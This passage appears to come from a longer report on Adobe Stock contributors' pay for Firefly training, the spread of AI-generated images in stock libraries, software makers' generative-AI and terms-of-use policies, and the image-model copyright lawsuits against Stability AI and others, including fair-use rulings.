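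When it announced the second bonus, Adobe (2024) gave a different account of how it pays for training. It said that contributors' regular licensing revenue "covers Firefly training" and that the bonus was recognition on top. But contributors would have earned that revenue from customers whether or not Adobe had trained a model, so it is hard to see what part of it is payment for the model.

### How much contributors received

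Contributors have posted some of their bonus amounts on Adobe's forums, under Hayward's post, under Adobe's *Announcing the 2025 Firefly bonus for Contributors* (2025) and in a thread called *BONUS* (2025). RedShark News, a site for film and video professionals, searched the forums for high figures.

| Year | What the contributor had uploaded | Bonus | Where reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Not stated | $65 | Replies to Hayward |
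| 2024 | More than 4,200 files | $2.52 | Replies to Hayward |
| 2024 | More than 25,000 AI-generated files | $1 | Replies to Hayward |
| 2025 | Not stated | $4.88 | Replies to Adobe |
| 2025 | AI-generated files only | $19.01 | *BONUS* |
| 2025 | About 600 files, with 20 downloads in the year | Nothing | *BONUS* |
| 2025 | About 10,000 photos | About $400 | RedShark News |

The $400 comes to 4 cents a photo, and the $2.52 to about 0.06 cents a file, although some of the contributor's files may not have counted that year. The forum volunteer Jill_C explained in *Contributor payments* (2024) that a contributor earns 33 per cent of a $2.99 licence, or about 99 cents. The owner of the 4,200 files therefore received less from a year of AI training than from three such sales.

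These figures come from people who chose to post, often because the amount surprised them, so they are a poor guide to the average. Contributors are also confused about the rules. One volunteer told a disappointed contributor that downloads don't count, though Adobe's FAQ says licences do. Another thought that Adobe pays nothing below $1, while a third guessed that it rounds small sums up to $1.

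The payout rules are better evidence of how small many bonuses are, because they come from Adobe. Contributors normally need $25 in their account before they can withdraw anything. For those who received the 2026 bonus, Adobe lowered this minimum to $1 for a single withdrawal between 17 September and 17 December 2026. Without the change, a contributor with $5 from sales and a $3 bonus would need another $17, which is 18 more sales at 99 cents, before withdrawing any money.

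Adobe would have little reason to make this exception unless it expected many recipients to have less than $25 in their accounts even with the bonus added. The exception is not evidence of how large the bigger bonuses were, since contributors could withdraw those without it. A few successful contributors could still be receiving hundreds of dollars.

### Other ways to pay

RedShark News defended the modest sums by noting that other AI companies take people's work without paying at all. Adobe similarly calls itself one of the first marketplaces to pay contributors for training. The comparison with scraping is fair, but other stock libraries are the more natural comparison because they also hold licences from their contributors.

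Getty Images built its image generator with the chip company Nvidia and trained it only on its own licensed creative library. According to Creative Bloq, Getty's contributors receive recurring payments when their content is in the training set. A contributor whose photograph stays in the set for five years should therefore keep being paid, whereas Adobe said it planned to base payment on new files and their sales. Creative Bloq gives no amounts, so Getty's payments could be very small.

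Adobe also requests training material at a price it sets. Through its "Missions", it invites selected contributors to supply content that the library lacks, for an additional payment. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Adobe had offered to pay for large batches of photographs of things like bananas or flags for AI training. Creative Bloq, citing Bloomberg, put the rate for video at around $3 a minute, for perpetual use without credit. Adobe (2026) reports that it licensed newly filmed material from creators and production teams around the world for Firefly Video Model 2, released in August 2026.

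Three dollars a minute is not generous, but people who accept it know what they are selling and can say no. These deals handle consent much better than the contributor agreement does, and they show that Adobe can ask first when it wants something it doesn't already have.

### Midjourney's pictures in Firefly

Adobe marketed Firefly as "commercially safe", in contrast to Midjourney, a rival image generator trained on pictures scraped from the web. In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that Adobe had trained Firefly partly on pictures made with Midjourney and other rival tools. The Star republished the report in full as *Adobe’s ‘ethical’ Firefly AI was trained on Midjourney images* (2024).

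Adobe began formally accepting AI-generated work on Adobe Stock in late 2022. Contributors uploaded pictures they had made with other companies' tools, and Adobe then trained Firefly on the collection, so it did not scrape these pictures. Adobe said AI-generated work made up about 5 per cent of the training images. A spokesperson said every submission, AI-generated or not, goes through "a rigorous moderation process" to keep out trademarks, recognisable characters and references to artists' names.

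In June 2023 Raúl Cerón, who works with the Adobe Stock community, had told contributors on the chat service Discord that the training set for the public version of Firefly would exclude generated content. By September Adobe had changed this plan, and Hayward explained on Discord that such images improved the training data. Sources inside the company told Bloomberg that there had been disagreement about using them since Firefly's early days. Adobe had disclosed the practice in its discussion groups for contributors and Firefly users, but never made it clear in its public presentations.

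Brian Penny, a writer who had uploaded thousands of AI-generated pictures, mostly made with Midjourney, was surprised to receive the first Firefly bonus. He still thought the decision to train on them was bad, and wanted Adobe to be more open about it.

Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor, told Bloomberg that training on AI images probably does not make Firefly less commercially safe, so little changes for a company worried about lawsuits. She also said it undermines the idea that Firefly is different from its competitors, and that Adobe wants "really cheap inputs". This second point matters more to an illustrator who objects to scraping. Midjourney was trained on the work of artists who had not agreed to it, and some of its output was then used to train Firefly because Adobe Stock contributors were allowed to upload it.

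Creative Bloq reported that some artists found AI-generated pictures when they searched Adobe Stock for their own names. This can happen when someone types an illustrator's name into Midjourney to get a certain style and then leaves the name in the picture's title or keywords. If Adobe trains on that picture with its caption, the model can learn to connect the name with an imitation of the artist's work. Adobe's moderation is supposed to catch these names. In September 2024 the head of Adobe Stock announced software to detect artists' names and a button for reporting them, but conceded that detection is "difficult and often imperfect" (Adobe, 2024).

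The five per cent share of AI-generated images is small, but Adobe could have made it zero, because contributors have to label AI-generated uploads. Its 2026 bonus still covers generative AI content considered for training, so the practice has continued. The current share is harder to know. The EU summary for Image Model 5 lists only Adobe's own models as sources of synthetic data, but that heading covers data made by or for Adobe. A Midjourney picture from a contributor would presumably count as licensed content and not appear there.

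### AI pictures in the library

AI-generated uploads have changed the marketplace where contributors sell their work. The Microstock Life, a newsletter for stock contributors, found 16,260,431 pictures labelled as AI-generated in September 2023. Bloomberg put the number at about 57 million in April 2024, or 14 per cent of the total. In February 2025 the contributor who complained about the missing opt-out counted 161,879,215 AI-generated pictures among 196,553,835 illustrations, or 82 per cent.

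The last figure covers illustrations only, and the share across the whole library is lower. RedShark News reported a total of more than 366 million images later in 2025. If that total includes all the AI illustrations, they make up about 44 per cent of it. In September 2025 a forum volunteer repeated a figure of more than 40 per cent without giving a source. Either way, the increase since April 2024 is at least 100 million pictures in under a year.

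The complaint from February 2025 was that Firefly competes with the people whose work made it possible, and that generated pictures now drown out the rest. The numbers support the second claim as far as supply goes. About 35 million illustrations in that count, roughly one in six, carried no AI label. But the count includes pictures that nobody will ever buy, and customers don't browse at random, so what they buy matters more. In September 2023, several of the most downloaded AI pictures, including the top one, were abstract backgrounds, according to The Microstock Life. An illustrator who sells backgrounds therefore has more to fear than one who sells detailed scenes of a particular trade or city.

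Adobe's main reply is that contributor earnings reached an all-time high in 2024, which the head of Adobe Stock attributed to strong growth in new contributors, submissions and licences. Total earnings can rise while the average contributor earns less, because more people are sharing them, and some of the new money goes to people who upload AI pictures. In the same post, Adobe says it tripled its moderation team and removed or reclassified more than 100,000 files, a small number compared with 57 million AI pictures. Adobe could answer the complaint much better by publishing average earnings per contributor since 2022, separately for people who upload AI pictures and people who don't, and it has the sales records to calculate them.

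## Adobe's 2024 terms dispute and the software makers that refused generative AI

Most Photoshop users have never sold a picture on Adobe Stock, so the contributor agreement doesn't apply to them. But in June 2024, many of them came to believe that Adobe had given itself the right to look through their files and use them to train Firefly. Adobe denied it, and in less than two weeks it added a promise to its terms that it would not train on customers' work. The makers of two drawing programs rejected generative AI, while the design program Figma trains on many customers' files unless they object.

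### Two weeks in June

According to *Adobe updates its Terms of Use following artist backlash* (Thacker, 2024), the disputed wording dates from 17 February, when Adobe changed its General Terms of Use. Few people noticed until a pop-up in June asked them to accept the terms again. One line stated that Adobe "may access your content through both automated and manual methods". The pop-up didn't explain why, and users had to accept the terms before they could carry on working.

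One commenter on Reddit concluded that Adobe could now "spy on all the projects being worked on right now", and others feared that their files would become training data. They misread the terms, but customers had reason to read a vague clause broadly, because Adobe had already relied on a general phrase in the Adobe Stock contract to train Firefly.

On 6 June Adobe published the old and new wording side by side and explained that it had added more human moderation. The new text, quoted in Thurrott's *Adobe Reiterates It Does Not Train Firefly AI on Customer Content*, allowed manual review for material such as child sexual abuse images, spam and phishing. Complaints continued, and on 10 June Adobe conceded that it "should have modernized our Terms of Use sooner", according to Malwarebytes' *Adobe clarifies Terms of Service change* (2024). No Film School's *Adobe Updates its Terms of Use* (2024)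 reported that Adobe also said it had never trained generative AI on customers' content or taken ownership of their work, and promised new terms by 18 June.

The new terms came out on time, with grey boxes that summarise the main sections in plain language. The summaries aren't legally binding, but Adobe also put its commitment on training in the binding text. The Adobe executive Scott Belsky told PetaPixel that people had been "justifiably concerned", but called some of the greatest fears unfounded. Thacker counted more than 500 replies to Adobe's announcement on social media. Most were negative, and some came from users who didn't believe the company.

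The promise required little change from Adobe, which said it already worked that way, but it helped customers because a contract is easier to enforce than a blog post.

### Running a service, moderating it and training on it

The dispute mixed up three permissions: a licence to run a cloud service, access for moderation, and permission to train AI. Adobe's General Terms, published on 3 October 2025 and still on its site in August 2026, deal with each separately and also contain a fourth, for what Adobe calls content analytics (Adobe, 2025).

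| Purpose | What Adobe may do | Which files | How a user can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the service | Copy, convert, display and pass on files as the user directs | Cloud | Keep files off Adobe's servers |
| Moderation | Scan for illegal or abusive content, with a person checking flagged files | Cloud | Keep files off Adobe's servers |
| Training generative models | Nothing, unless the user submits work to Adobe Stock or asks for a custom model | Cloud and local | No need to |
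| Content analytics | Study how people use the software and features of their files, such as file type | Cloud | Opt out |

Without the first licence, Adobe would risk infringing its customers' copyright whenever it stored a file for them, because a backup is a copy and Adobe counts a thumbnail as a derivative work. The licence is worldwide and royalty-free, but it applies "solely for the purpose of operating the Services and Software on your behalf". Adobe may not use the files in its own marketing. Adobe Stock contributors grant a much wider licence.

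Adobe promises not to scan or review files on the user's own computer. But its definition of cloud content includes anything a user uploads to its servers or creates with its cloud services, which would cover the masked picture that Generative Fill sends. A retoucher who saves every file to a local disk therefore seems to expose part of a picture to automatic moderation scanning each time they use Generative Fill. A tool that runs on the user's machine, as the Remove tool now can, avoids this.

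The ban on training also covers outside models, but less directly. Adobe's (2026) generative AI terms, which took effect on 23 April, leave the use of those models to third-party terms, and the General Terms make users responsible for following those third-party terms. Adobe says elsewhere that its agreements with partner companies forbid them to train on users' content. Users aren't parties to those agreements, so they would probably have to rely on Adobe to enforce them. Business customers have separate terms, under which Adobe may train a generative model on their data only with written consent or for that customer's sole benefit.

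Adobe's terms protect users least in its beta programs. Beta users agree that Adobe may analyse their content, including by human review, even if they have opted out of analytics. That clause isn't limited to cloud files, although Adobe says in another section of the same terms that it never reviews local ones. The conflict matters to anyone trying the AI Assistant in the beta edition of Photoshop. The ban on generative AI training has no exception for betas, but a designer who has promised a client confidentiality would be wise to keep that client's files out of them.

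Adobe can also change any of these terms. It promises notice of important changes, but a customer who disagrees must stop using the software and cancel. That would be the only remedy even if Adobe dropped the training clause, though Adobe would find it hard to do so unnoticed after June 2024.

### What other makers decided

Celsys, the Japanese company behind the drawing program Clip Studio Paint, had faced its own backlash from users in 2022. On 29 November it announced that a palette for generating images with Stable Diffusion would arrive a week later. The company had approached the feature carefully. In *Clip Studio Paint to include experimental image generator palette in Winter Update* (2022), Celsys said it would not train on users' pictures and planned an anonymous survey and a public archive of the results. It also warned that it couldn't guarantee the images would not infringe other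 people's rights.

Celsys withdrew the palette three days later. Its *Clip Studio Paint will no longer implement an image generator function* (2022) lists users' objections. Users objected that Stable Diffusion exploited other artists, who had not opted in to its training data. They feared that people would start to assume anything drawn in Clip Studio Paint was AI work, and some wanted Celsys to work on existing features first. These objections had little to do with users' own files, so a commitment like Adobe's would not have satisfied them.

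Celsys's promise was narrower than a ban on AI. It ruled out image generators that raise "this kind of concern", which leaves room for a model trained on licensed pictures, and Celsys already offered AI functions for colouring and estimating poses. Celsys seems to have kept its promise so far. Version 5.0, released in March 2026, added line smoothing and a posable 3D hand (Thacker, 2026, *Celsys releases Clip Studio Paint 5*), and the July update added watercolour effects and filters.

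Procreate, an Australian drawing app for the iPad, went further. In August 2024 its chief executive, James Cuda, said in a video that "I really f— hate generative AI", and the company wrote in the caption that "we're never going there", according to Fortune (2024). The position was still on the company's website in August 2026. In *AI is not our future*, the company calls generative AI "built on a foundation of theft" but sees merit in machine learning in general, and says that it has no access to users' art, by design. If so, Procreate has no files to moderate or train on, which protects users better than a clause in the terms of use that the company could rewrite.

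Affinity, a suite of design programs that competes with Adobe's, looked like the obvious alternative during the dispute, and its maker put it on sale at half price in June 2024 (Notebookcheck, 2024). Canva, the online design company, had bought Affinity a few months earlier. In October 2025 Canva relaunched it as a single free program, with generative tools for people who also pay for a Canva plan, so anyone who had switched to avoid such tools would have found them in the new version. Canva said at the time that it did not train AI on files in Affinity, which stay on the user's device, and that its privacy settings apply to files uploaded to Canva.

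Figma, which designers use mainly for websites and apps, chose to train AI on customers' files. Figma (2024) emailed customers to announce a "content training" setting that would take effect on 15 August 2024, and told them that by continuing to use Figma, or merely keeping files there, they agreed to the new terms. Teams that switch the setting off can still use the AI features, but if they switch it off after that date, Figma excludes only new content and edits from training.

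Figma's AI training is on by default for the Starter and Professional plans and off for the Organization and Enterprise plans, according to *Figma AI Training Opt Out Guide* (Martisiute, 2026). Individual designers and small studios are therefore the most likely to be included without having chosen to be. Only an administrator can change the setting, so a freelancer who works in a client's files depends on the client's choice. Figma says it removes identifying details before training and excludes education and government accounts, IT Brief UK reported. The University of Notre Dame still advises its users to turn the setting off.

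In November 2025 a startup founder, Raza Khan, sued Figma on behalf of its subscribers, alleging that the company "never asked its customers for permission", according to Bloomberg Law's *Figma Trained AI on User Data Without Consent, Class Action Says* (2025). Figma replied that it uses no customer data for training "without explicit authorization", as quoted in LexisNexis' *Figma sued for allegedly misusing customer data for AI training*. A setting that is on by default does not seem to count as explicit authorization.

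The period before the setting existed may matter more. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, Figma began building the systems behind its AI search in January 2024, and the work involved processing billions of design elements from customers' live files. AWS gives no date for the processing, so some or all of it may have happened after customers could refuse. The court hasn't examined any of this. Judge Charles Breyer ruled in May 2026 that Khan had accepted terms that send such disputes to a private arbitrator (Bloomberg Law, *Startup Founder Must Arbitrate AI Training Claims Against Figma*, 2026).

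### What it costs to leave

Learning a new program costs more than buying it, and the purchase price is rarely the obstacle to switching. Thacker gives $63 for a permanent licence to the basic edition of Clip Studio Paint and $277 for the full one, and Procreate is a one-time purchase. A designer who charges $50 an hour and works at half speed for the first two weeks would lose 40 hours, or $2,000, about seven times the price of the full edition of Clip Studio Paint.

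File formats make it hard for some people to leave Photoshop and hardly matter to others. Clip Studio Paint can open and save PSD files, Photoshop's own format, according to its Microsoft Store listing, but that doesn't guarantee that every layer and effect stays editable. An illustrator who delivers a flattened picture can draw it in any program, but a retoucher who has to return an agency's layered Photoshop file in the same state is in effect tied to Photoshop. Procreate doesn't run on desktop computers, and neither it nor Clip Studio Paint is built for preparing advertising campaigns.

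Subscribers who cancel also have to move their files off Adobe's servers within 30 days, after which Adobe may delete them. A designer employed by an agency may not be able to cancel, since under a business plan the employer holds the licence and controls the files.

The threat to leave Adobe is therefore realistic from illustrators but weak from retouchers and production designers. Leaving also offers only partial protection. An illustrator who moves to Procreate keeps new work out of Adobe's reach, but the pictures already on their portfolio site can still be scraped, and their clients can still use Generative Fill.

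Public complaint has worked better than the threat of leaving, at least on some points. Celsys dropped its generator within three days, while Adobe changed its contract but kept adding generative tools. Users asked the two companies for different things, though. Clip Studio Paint's users wanted the generator gone, and Celsys could drop an experiment it had planned to end anyway once version 2 came out, whereas Adobe had already built Firefly into its main product.

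### Do customers ask for these tools?

Adobe says it adds generative tools because customers want them. It says it often receives requests for more models, particularly for generating ideas, and that it lets users decide whether to use the tools because their opinions vary widely. Some users want a switch that removes the tools altogether. Before it changed its mind, Celsys similarly argued that generative AI could become a powerful assistant for all creators.

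In *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?*, Foley (2026) reports that more than half of creatives in a June 2026 survey used AI, with higher adoption among those who can "afford to take the risk". But using a tool is weaker evidence of demand than requesting it. A designer may use Generative Expand because competitors deliver banners faster with it, and would perhaps prefer that nobody had it. Adobe has the feature requests and could publish their number and content.

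Refusing generative AI hasn't obviously hurt the makers that did it. Procreate has about 30 million users, according to Notebookcheck, and Celsys claims 60 million for its app (*Clip Studio Paint, the painting app used by 60 million people worldwide*, 2026). But their customers mostly want to draw and would have no reason to open a program that drew for them, whereas many Photoshop users want to clean up and resize existing pictures and would still use a program that did this for them. A maker of retouching software would therefore take a much larger risk than Procreate did by refusing generative AI, and none of the companies here has tried it.

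## Artists' and Getty Images' lawsuits over models trained on web pictures

While Procreate and Celsys kept image generators out of their programs, Adobe continued to add them, including some from other companies. Runway, which supplies models for Adobe's Firefly app, is a defendant in the first class action artists brought against image-generation companies. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models in Generative Fill, is not a defendant, but its founders include Rombach and other researchers who developed Stable Diffusion, the main model at issue in that lawsuit.

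Courts have not settled whether developers may train image models on pictures copied from the web without permission. A designer who picks an outside model therefore takes on a legal uncertainty that Adobe built Firefly to avoid.

### What "commercially safe" covers

Adobe said it had the rights to the pictures used to train Firefly, and it offered some customers an indemnity, a promise to cover their legal costs if the output turned out to infringe. Licensed training data can't rule out every claim. When Firefly was new, an Adobe executive conceded that "the risk is never zero, hence why we offer indemnification", as Futurism reported.

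The first part applies only to Adobe's own models. In November 2026, Generative Fill also offered Google's Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2 and several versions of FLUX, according to Adobe. Google's models are also available in two of the new functions of Photoshop 2027, Generative Recompose and Generative Restyle. Adobe makes users responsible for judging whether an outside model suits their project, and they must accept a notice before using one. Adobe's Creative Agent can also pick the model for the designer.

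A marketing page from Adobe nevertheless describes what these models make as "commercial-use ready". That may be true in that Adobe's terms let a customer sell the result, but someone else may still have a claim to it. Ian Dean wrote in Creative Bloq's *Is Adobe Firefly still a safe AI model* (2026) that "a Firefly badge isn't necessarily the same as a Firefly guarantee", and argued that Adobe should explain the difference when a customer generates an image, not in the small print.

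The indemnity now covers some outside models, but only for customers whose contracts include it:

| Model | Where Photoshop offers it | Adobe's indemnity |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly | Generative Fill, Generative Expand and others | Yes, for listed functions outside beta |
| Google's Nano Banana models | Generative Fill, Prompt to edit and others | Since 8 May 2026, under certain enterprise licences |
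| OpenAI's GPT Image 2 | Prompt to edit, Camera Angles | Since 8 May 2026, under certain enterprise licences |
| FLUX | Generative Fill, Prompt to edit | Not on Adobe's list |

The second and third rows come from Adobe's *Creative Partner Models Overview* (2026), which names the Creative Cloud Edition 4 with Premium Stock plan. A freelancer on an individual subscription probably has no indemnity for any model. Indemnity also depends on who exports the file, under Adobe's product description for Firefly. If a freelancer generates a fill and exports the finished picture on a personal plan, the agency's indemnity doesn't seem to apply.

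Adobe's *Creative Partner Model Supplemental Coverage* (2026), which applies to outside models, covers claims that the "unmodified" output infringes a copyright or similar right. It excludes trade mark claims and claims that arise from the customer's own input or from combining the output with other material. These terms suit generative fill badly, because designers use it to combine generated content with an existing picture.

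Suppose an agency uses Nano Banana to add a bowl of olives to the olive oil banner, and a photographer complains that the bowl copies one of her photographs. If her claim is only about the bowl, the agency can argue that the rest of the banner is irrelevant. If she says the banner copies her arrangement of bowl, bottle and light, Adobe could refuse to cover that part, since the bottle came from the agency. And if a retoucher has repainted the rim of the bowl, Adobe could say that the output is no longer unmodified. Nobody has tested these terms in a reported case, so an agency can't be sure how Adobe would read them.

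Firefly is therefore still the safer choice in Photoshop for clients worried about lawsuits, and Digital Camera World recommends it for that purpose. How much safer it is depends on what courts decide about the other models.

### Andersen v. Stability AI

In January 2023 the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the illustrators Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt on behalf of artists generally. Stability AI distributes Stable Diffusion, Midjourney sells its own generator, and DeviantArt, a site where artists post work, had added a generator called DreamUp. Seven more artists joined later, including the fantasy painter Grzegorz Rutkowski, and the plaintiffs added Runway as a defendant.

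The artists' simplest claim is that Stable Diffusion's developers infringed copyright by downloading pictures to train the model. The developers used LAION-5B, a list of about five billion pictures on the web. The list contains only links and captions, so anyone who trains on it must first download the pictures.

Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the lawsuit in October 2023, leaving only this training claim against Stability. He allowed the artists to amend their complaint and told them to explain what they meant by saying the model contained "compressed copies" of their work. After they amended it, he let the copyright claims go ahead in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024).

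The artists now argue that the trained model is a copy or adaptation of their pictures. If so, Stability distributes their work each time someone downloads the model. They quoted Stability's chief executive as saying that the company compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that can "recreate" any of them.

The remark can't be literally true. Two gigabytes divided among five billion pictures leaves 0.4 bytes for each, or about three bits, while the colour of one ordinary pixel takes 24 bits. Even if the developers used only a tenth of the list, each picture would get four bytes. The model can't store most of its training pictures in a recoverable form.

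Stable Diffusion can store a few of the pictures it was trained on. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2023) chose the 350,000 pictures that recurred most often in its training data and generated 500 images from the caption of each. They found near-copies of 109 originals, or 0.03 per cent. The model is presumably much less likely to reproduce an illustration that appeared on the web only once. The low rate doesn't help Stability against the owner of one of the 109, though, and nobody has shown that the test found every picture the model can reproduce.

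At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so Orrick did not have to decide how much the model contains. He held that a model could contain works as "algorithmic or mathematical representations" and still infringe, because copyright doesn't depend on the medium that holds the copy. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2024) highlighted this point in its summary, since both the model claim and the distribution claim depend on it.

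The artists also claim inducement, which makes a company liable for encouraging other people to infringe. Stability replied that Stable Diffusion has many lawful uses and that one loose remark by its chief executive doesn't show an intention to promote copying. American law protects sellers of video recorders, which people can use lawfully or unlawfully. Orrick thought this case was different because the artists allege that the developers built the product largely from copyrighted works and that it uses those works whenever it runs. The court will need evidence to decide whether reproduction is a glitch, as Stability says, or part of the design.

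The inducement claim may have become harder to win since March 2026, when the US Supreme Court limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. Midjourney has cited the ruling in a separate lawsuit by film studios, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The studios answer that a company can still be liable for deliberately promoting infringement. The dispute doesn't affect the claim that developers copied pictures for training, which concerns the companies' own actions.

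The artists lost several claims that didn't rest on copying. They said the companies had violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) by removing signatures and watermarks. Orrick held that this part of the Act requires an identical copy, which the artists had not alleged, though he acknowledged that courts disagree. He found that federal copyright law displaced their unjust enrichment claim. He also dismissed the claim that DeviantArt broke its contract with its users, according to The Fashion Law's *Snapshot*.

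Midjourney faces a separate claim under the Lanham Act, the federal trade mark statute. Its chief executive posted a list of 4,700 artists on Discord to show which styles the generator could produce. Five of the plaintiffs were on the list, and they argue that customers would think they endorsed the product. Copyright doesn't protect a style, so this claim may come closer to what bothers illustrators whose names have become prompts. But it helps only artists well known enough for people to recognise their names.

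Artists must register their copyrights before they can sue. Midjourney pointed out that two of the three registrations listed for the painter Gerald Brom seemed to cover only text. The proposed classes for damages over the LAION lists include only owners of registered works, so they would leave out illustrators who never registered anything.

Orrick has twice postponed the hearing on summary judgment, in which a judge decides without a trial, both times at the artists' request. He first moved it from November 2026 to February 2027 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). In September 2026 he moved it to 29 September 2027, over Stability's opposition. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) quotes him as writing, "I do not expect to grant any further continuances." At the September 2027 hearing he will also consider whether the artists may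 represent a class. He has not set a trial date.

### Getty Images in the English High Court

Getty Images, the picture agency, also sued Stability in 2023. Its London case reached judgment first, in November 2025, but by then Getty had dropped the claim most artists cared about, that training the model on its pictures infringed copyright.

Getty claimed that Stability infringed its copyright by training Stable Diffusion on millions of its photographs. UK copyright law covers copying in the UK, and Getty had no evidence that the training happened there. It withdrew the claim during the trial in June 2025. It also dropped its complaint about generated pictures that resembled its own, after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them. The High Court therefore never decided whether training on scraped pictures infringes UK copyright.

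Getty's remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement. UK law prohibits importing or dealing in infringing copies made abroad, and an imported article counts as one if making it in the UK would have been an infringement. Getty argued that training would have infringed if Stability had done it in the UK, and that the model was therefore an infringing copy when Stability made it available to British users.

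Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" need not be a physical object and could include a model that people download. But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, rejecting Getty's argument that it was enough for the making of the model to involve infringement. A pirated DVD contains the film, but Stable Diffusion's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, had never contained Getty's photographs, even though the developers used copies of the photographs to set them.

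Orrick and Smith answered different questions, although their rulings seem to contradict each other. Orrick asked whether artists could try to prove that a model contains their work, while Smith heard expert evidence about one model and interpreted a British statute. A week after Smith's judgment, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's language models had memorised the lyrics of several songs, and that storing them in the model was reproduction. If judges follow the evidence in this way, a model could be an infringing copy of a picture it has memorised but not of one it has only learned from.

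As long as the London ruling stands, a developer can train a model in a country with looser rules and then offer it in the UK. Getty took the question to the Court of Appeal in 2026. The law firm Pinsent Masons pointed out in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* that the appeal is limited. Since Getty withdrew the training claim, the appeal judges can't rule on it either.

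Getty won a limited victory on trade marks. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes generated pictures with a garbled "Getty Images" or "iStock" watermark, and Smith found that some of these infringed Getty's marks. She described her findings as historic and extremely limited, and Getty failed to show that later versions had the same problem or that its reputation had been damaged. Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, stresses that Stability bore the liability and could not pass it on to users. A designer who published a fill with such a watermark might still face a claim, and Adobe's cover for outside models excludes trade marks.

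### Fair use, factor by factor

The US Copyright Office applied the four fair use factors to AI training in a report released in pre-publication form in May 2025. President Trump dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, a day later. The report doesn't bind any court, but judges and lawyers on both sides have had to address its arguments.

When courts consider the purpose and character of a use, they ask whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original. The U.S. Copyright Office treated this as a matter of degree. It concluded that training a general model on a large and varied collection will often be transformative, but much less so if the developer uses the model to produce works for the same audience as the originals. It rejected the comparison between training a model and teaching an art student, because a student remembers pictures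 imperfectly and can't produce thousands of new ones in an afternoon.

Developers compare training with Google's scanning of whole books to make them searchable, which an appeal court accepted as fair use in 2015. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightsholders, disputes the comparison in a brief for the lawsuits against OpenAI. The Alliance relies on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which Warhol based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. Warhol's foundation had licensed the portrait to a magazine, as photographers do with their own pictures. The Court held that this shared purpose counted against fair use, although Warhol had changed the picture's appearance.

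The Warhol decision seems to favour the artists in disputes over image generators. A generated bowl of olives takes the place of a stock photograph of one, whereas a search result can lead a reader to a book. Generative fill also has uses that don't compete with anyone's picture, such as painting pavement over a lamp post. These uses are difficult to treat separately because a developer copies the training pictures once, for a model that does both.

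**The nature of the work** favours artists, because copyright most strongly protects creative work such as illustrations and art photographs. This factor usually carries little weight. A plain catalogue photograph would give its owner a weaker argument than a painting would.

Developers copy entire pictures, and taking that much normally counts against fair use. The Office thought it could be reasonable if the purpose is transformative and the model needs whole works, particularly if the developer prevents the model from reproducing them for users. An image model needs whole pictures to learn composition. Given the findings of Carlini and colleagues, a developer who leaves out duplicate pictures and blocks near-copies has a better case.

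The Office described several kinds of harm to the market. A model may reproduce a work and replace sales of it. Developers may avoid paying for an available training licence. A model may also flood the market with works that compete with the originals without copying them, which is called market dilution.

The argument about lost licences may be circular, since a fee for training is lost only if the law requires one. In cases about books, two judges have refused to count lost training fees as harm. The Copyright Alliance answers that a real market for training licences exists. That is easier to show for pictures than for books, because stock libraries, including Adobe's, already supply training images for money. A court might therefore be more willing to count lost training fees for photographers than for novelists, though no court has yet done so.

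### Market dilution

Suppose an illustrator licenses a set of botanical patterns 100 times a year. Customers then start generating their own patterns, and her sales fall to 60 licences a year. None of the generated patterns resembles hers closely enough to infringe, so she has no claim against the customers. Under the dilution theory, her 40 lost sales still count against the developer who copied her patterns to train the model.

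In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within two days of each other and disagreed about whether competition from a model's output counts against fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use. He compared the authors' complaint about competing works to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books, and he concluded that copyright doesn't protect authors from that sort of competition.

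In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison between training a model and teaching children, because one person can use a model to generate countless competing works in very little time. He expected this market dilution to defeat fair use in many cases. Meta won anyway, because the plaintiffs offered hardly any evidence that its model was reducing sales of their books. Chhabria also thought generated novels would probably take few readers from famous authors but could do much more damage to ordinary romances or spy stories. By the same reasoning, generated images would probably do less harm to a well-known magazine illustrator than to someone who sells abstract backgrounds.

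A developer's best reply is that our illustrator lost sales because the model exists, not because the developer copied her patterns. If the developer had left them out, the model would still generate patterns, and she would have lost the same 40 sales. Adobe's Firefly strengthens this argument, since Adobe says it had permission for its training pictures, yet Firefly competes with illustrators too. If a lawful model does the same damage, it is hard to blame the damage on infringement.

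Artists can answer with the Supreme Court's test, under which courts consider what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did. Leaving out one illustrator's patterns would make no difference to a model, but a developer who could not copy any unlicensed picture would have a much worse model or would have to pay for a better one. On that view, the right comparison is a market where developers buy their training pictures. Illustrators would still face competition, but they would receive some of the money. This seems the better reading of the test, though it suggests the harm is smaller than the full 40 sales.

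By late 2026 the main American cases stood as follows:

| Case | Training material | Fair use | Market dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Summaries from Westlaw, a legal database | Rejected in February 2025, then appealed | Judge relied on direct competition instead |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Books | Accepted for training, but not for keeping a library of pirated copies | Rejected |
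| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Books | Accepted | Accepted in principle, but not proved |
| The lawsuits against OpenAI | Newspaper articles and books | Awaiting a ruling | In dispute |
| *Andersen v. Stability AI* | Pictures | Hearing in September 2027 | Not yet argued before the judge |

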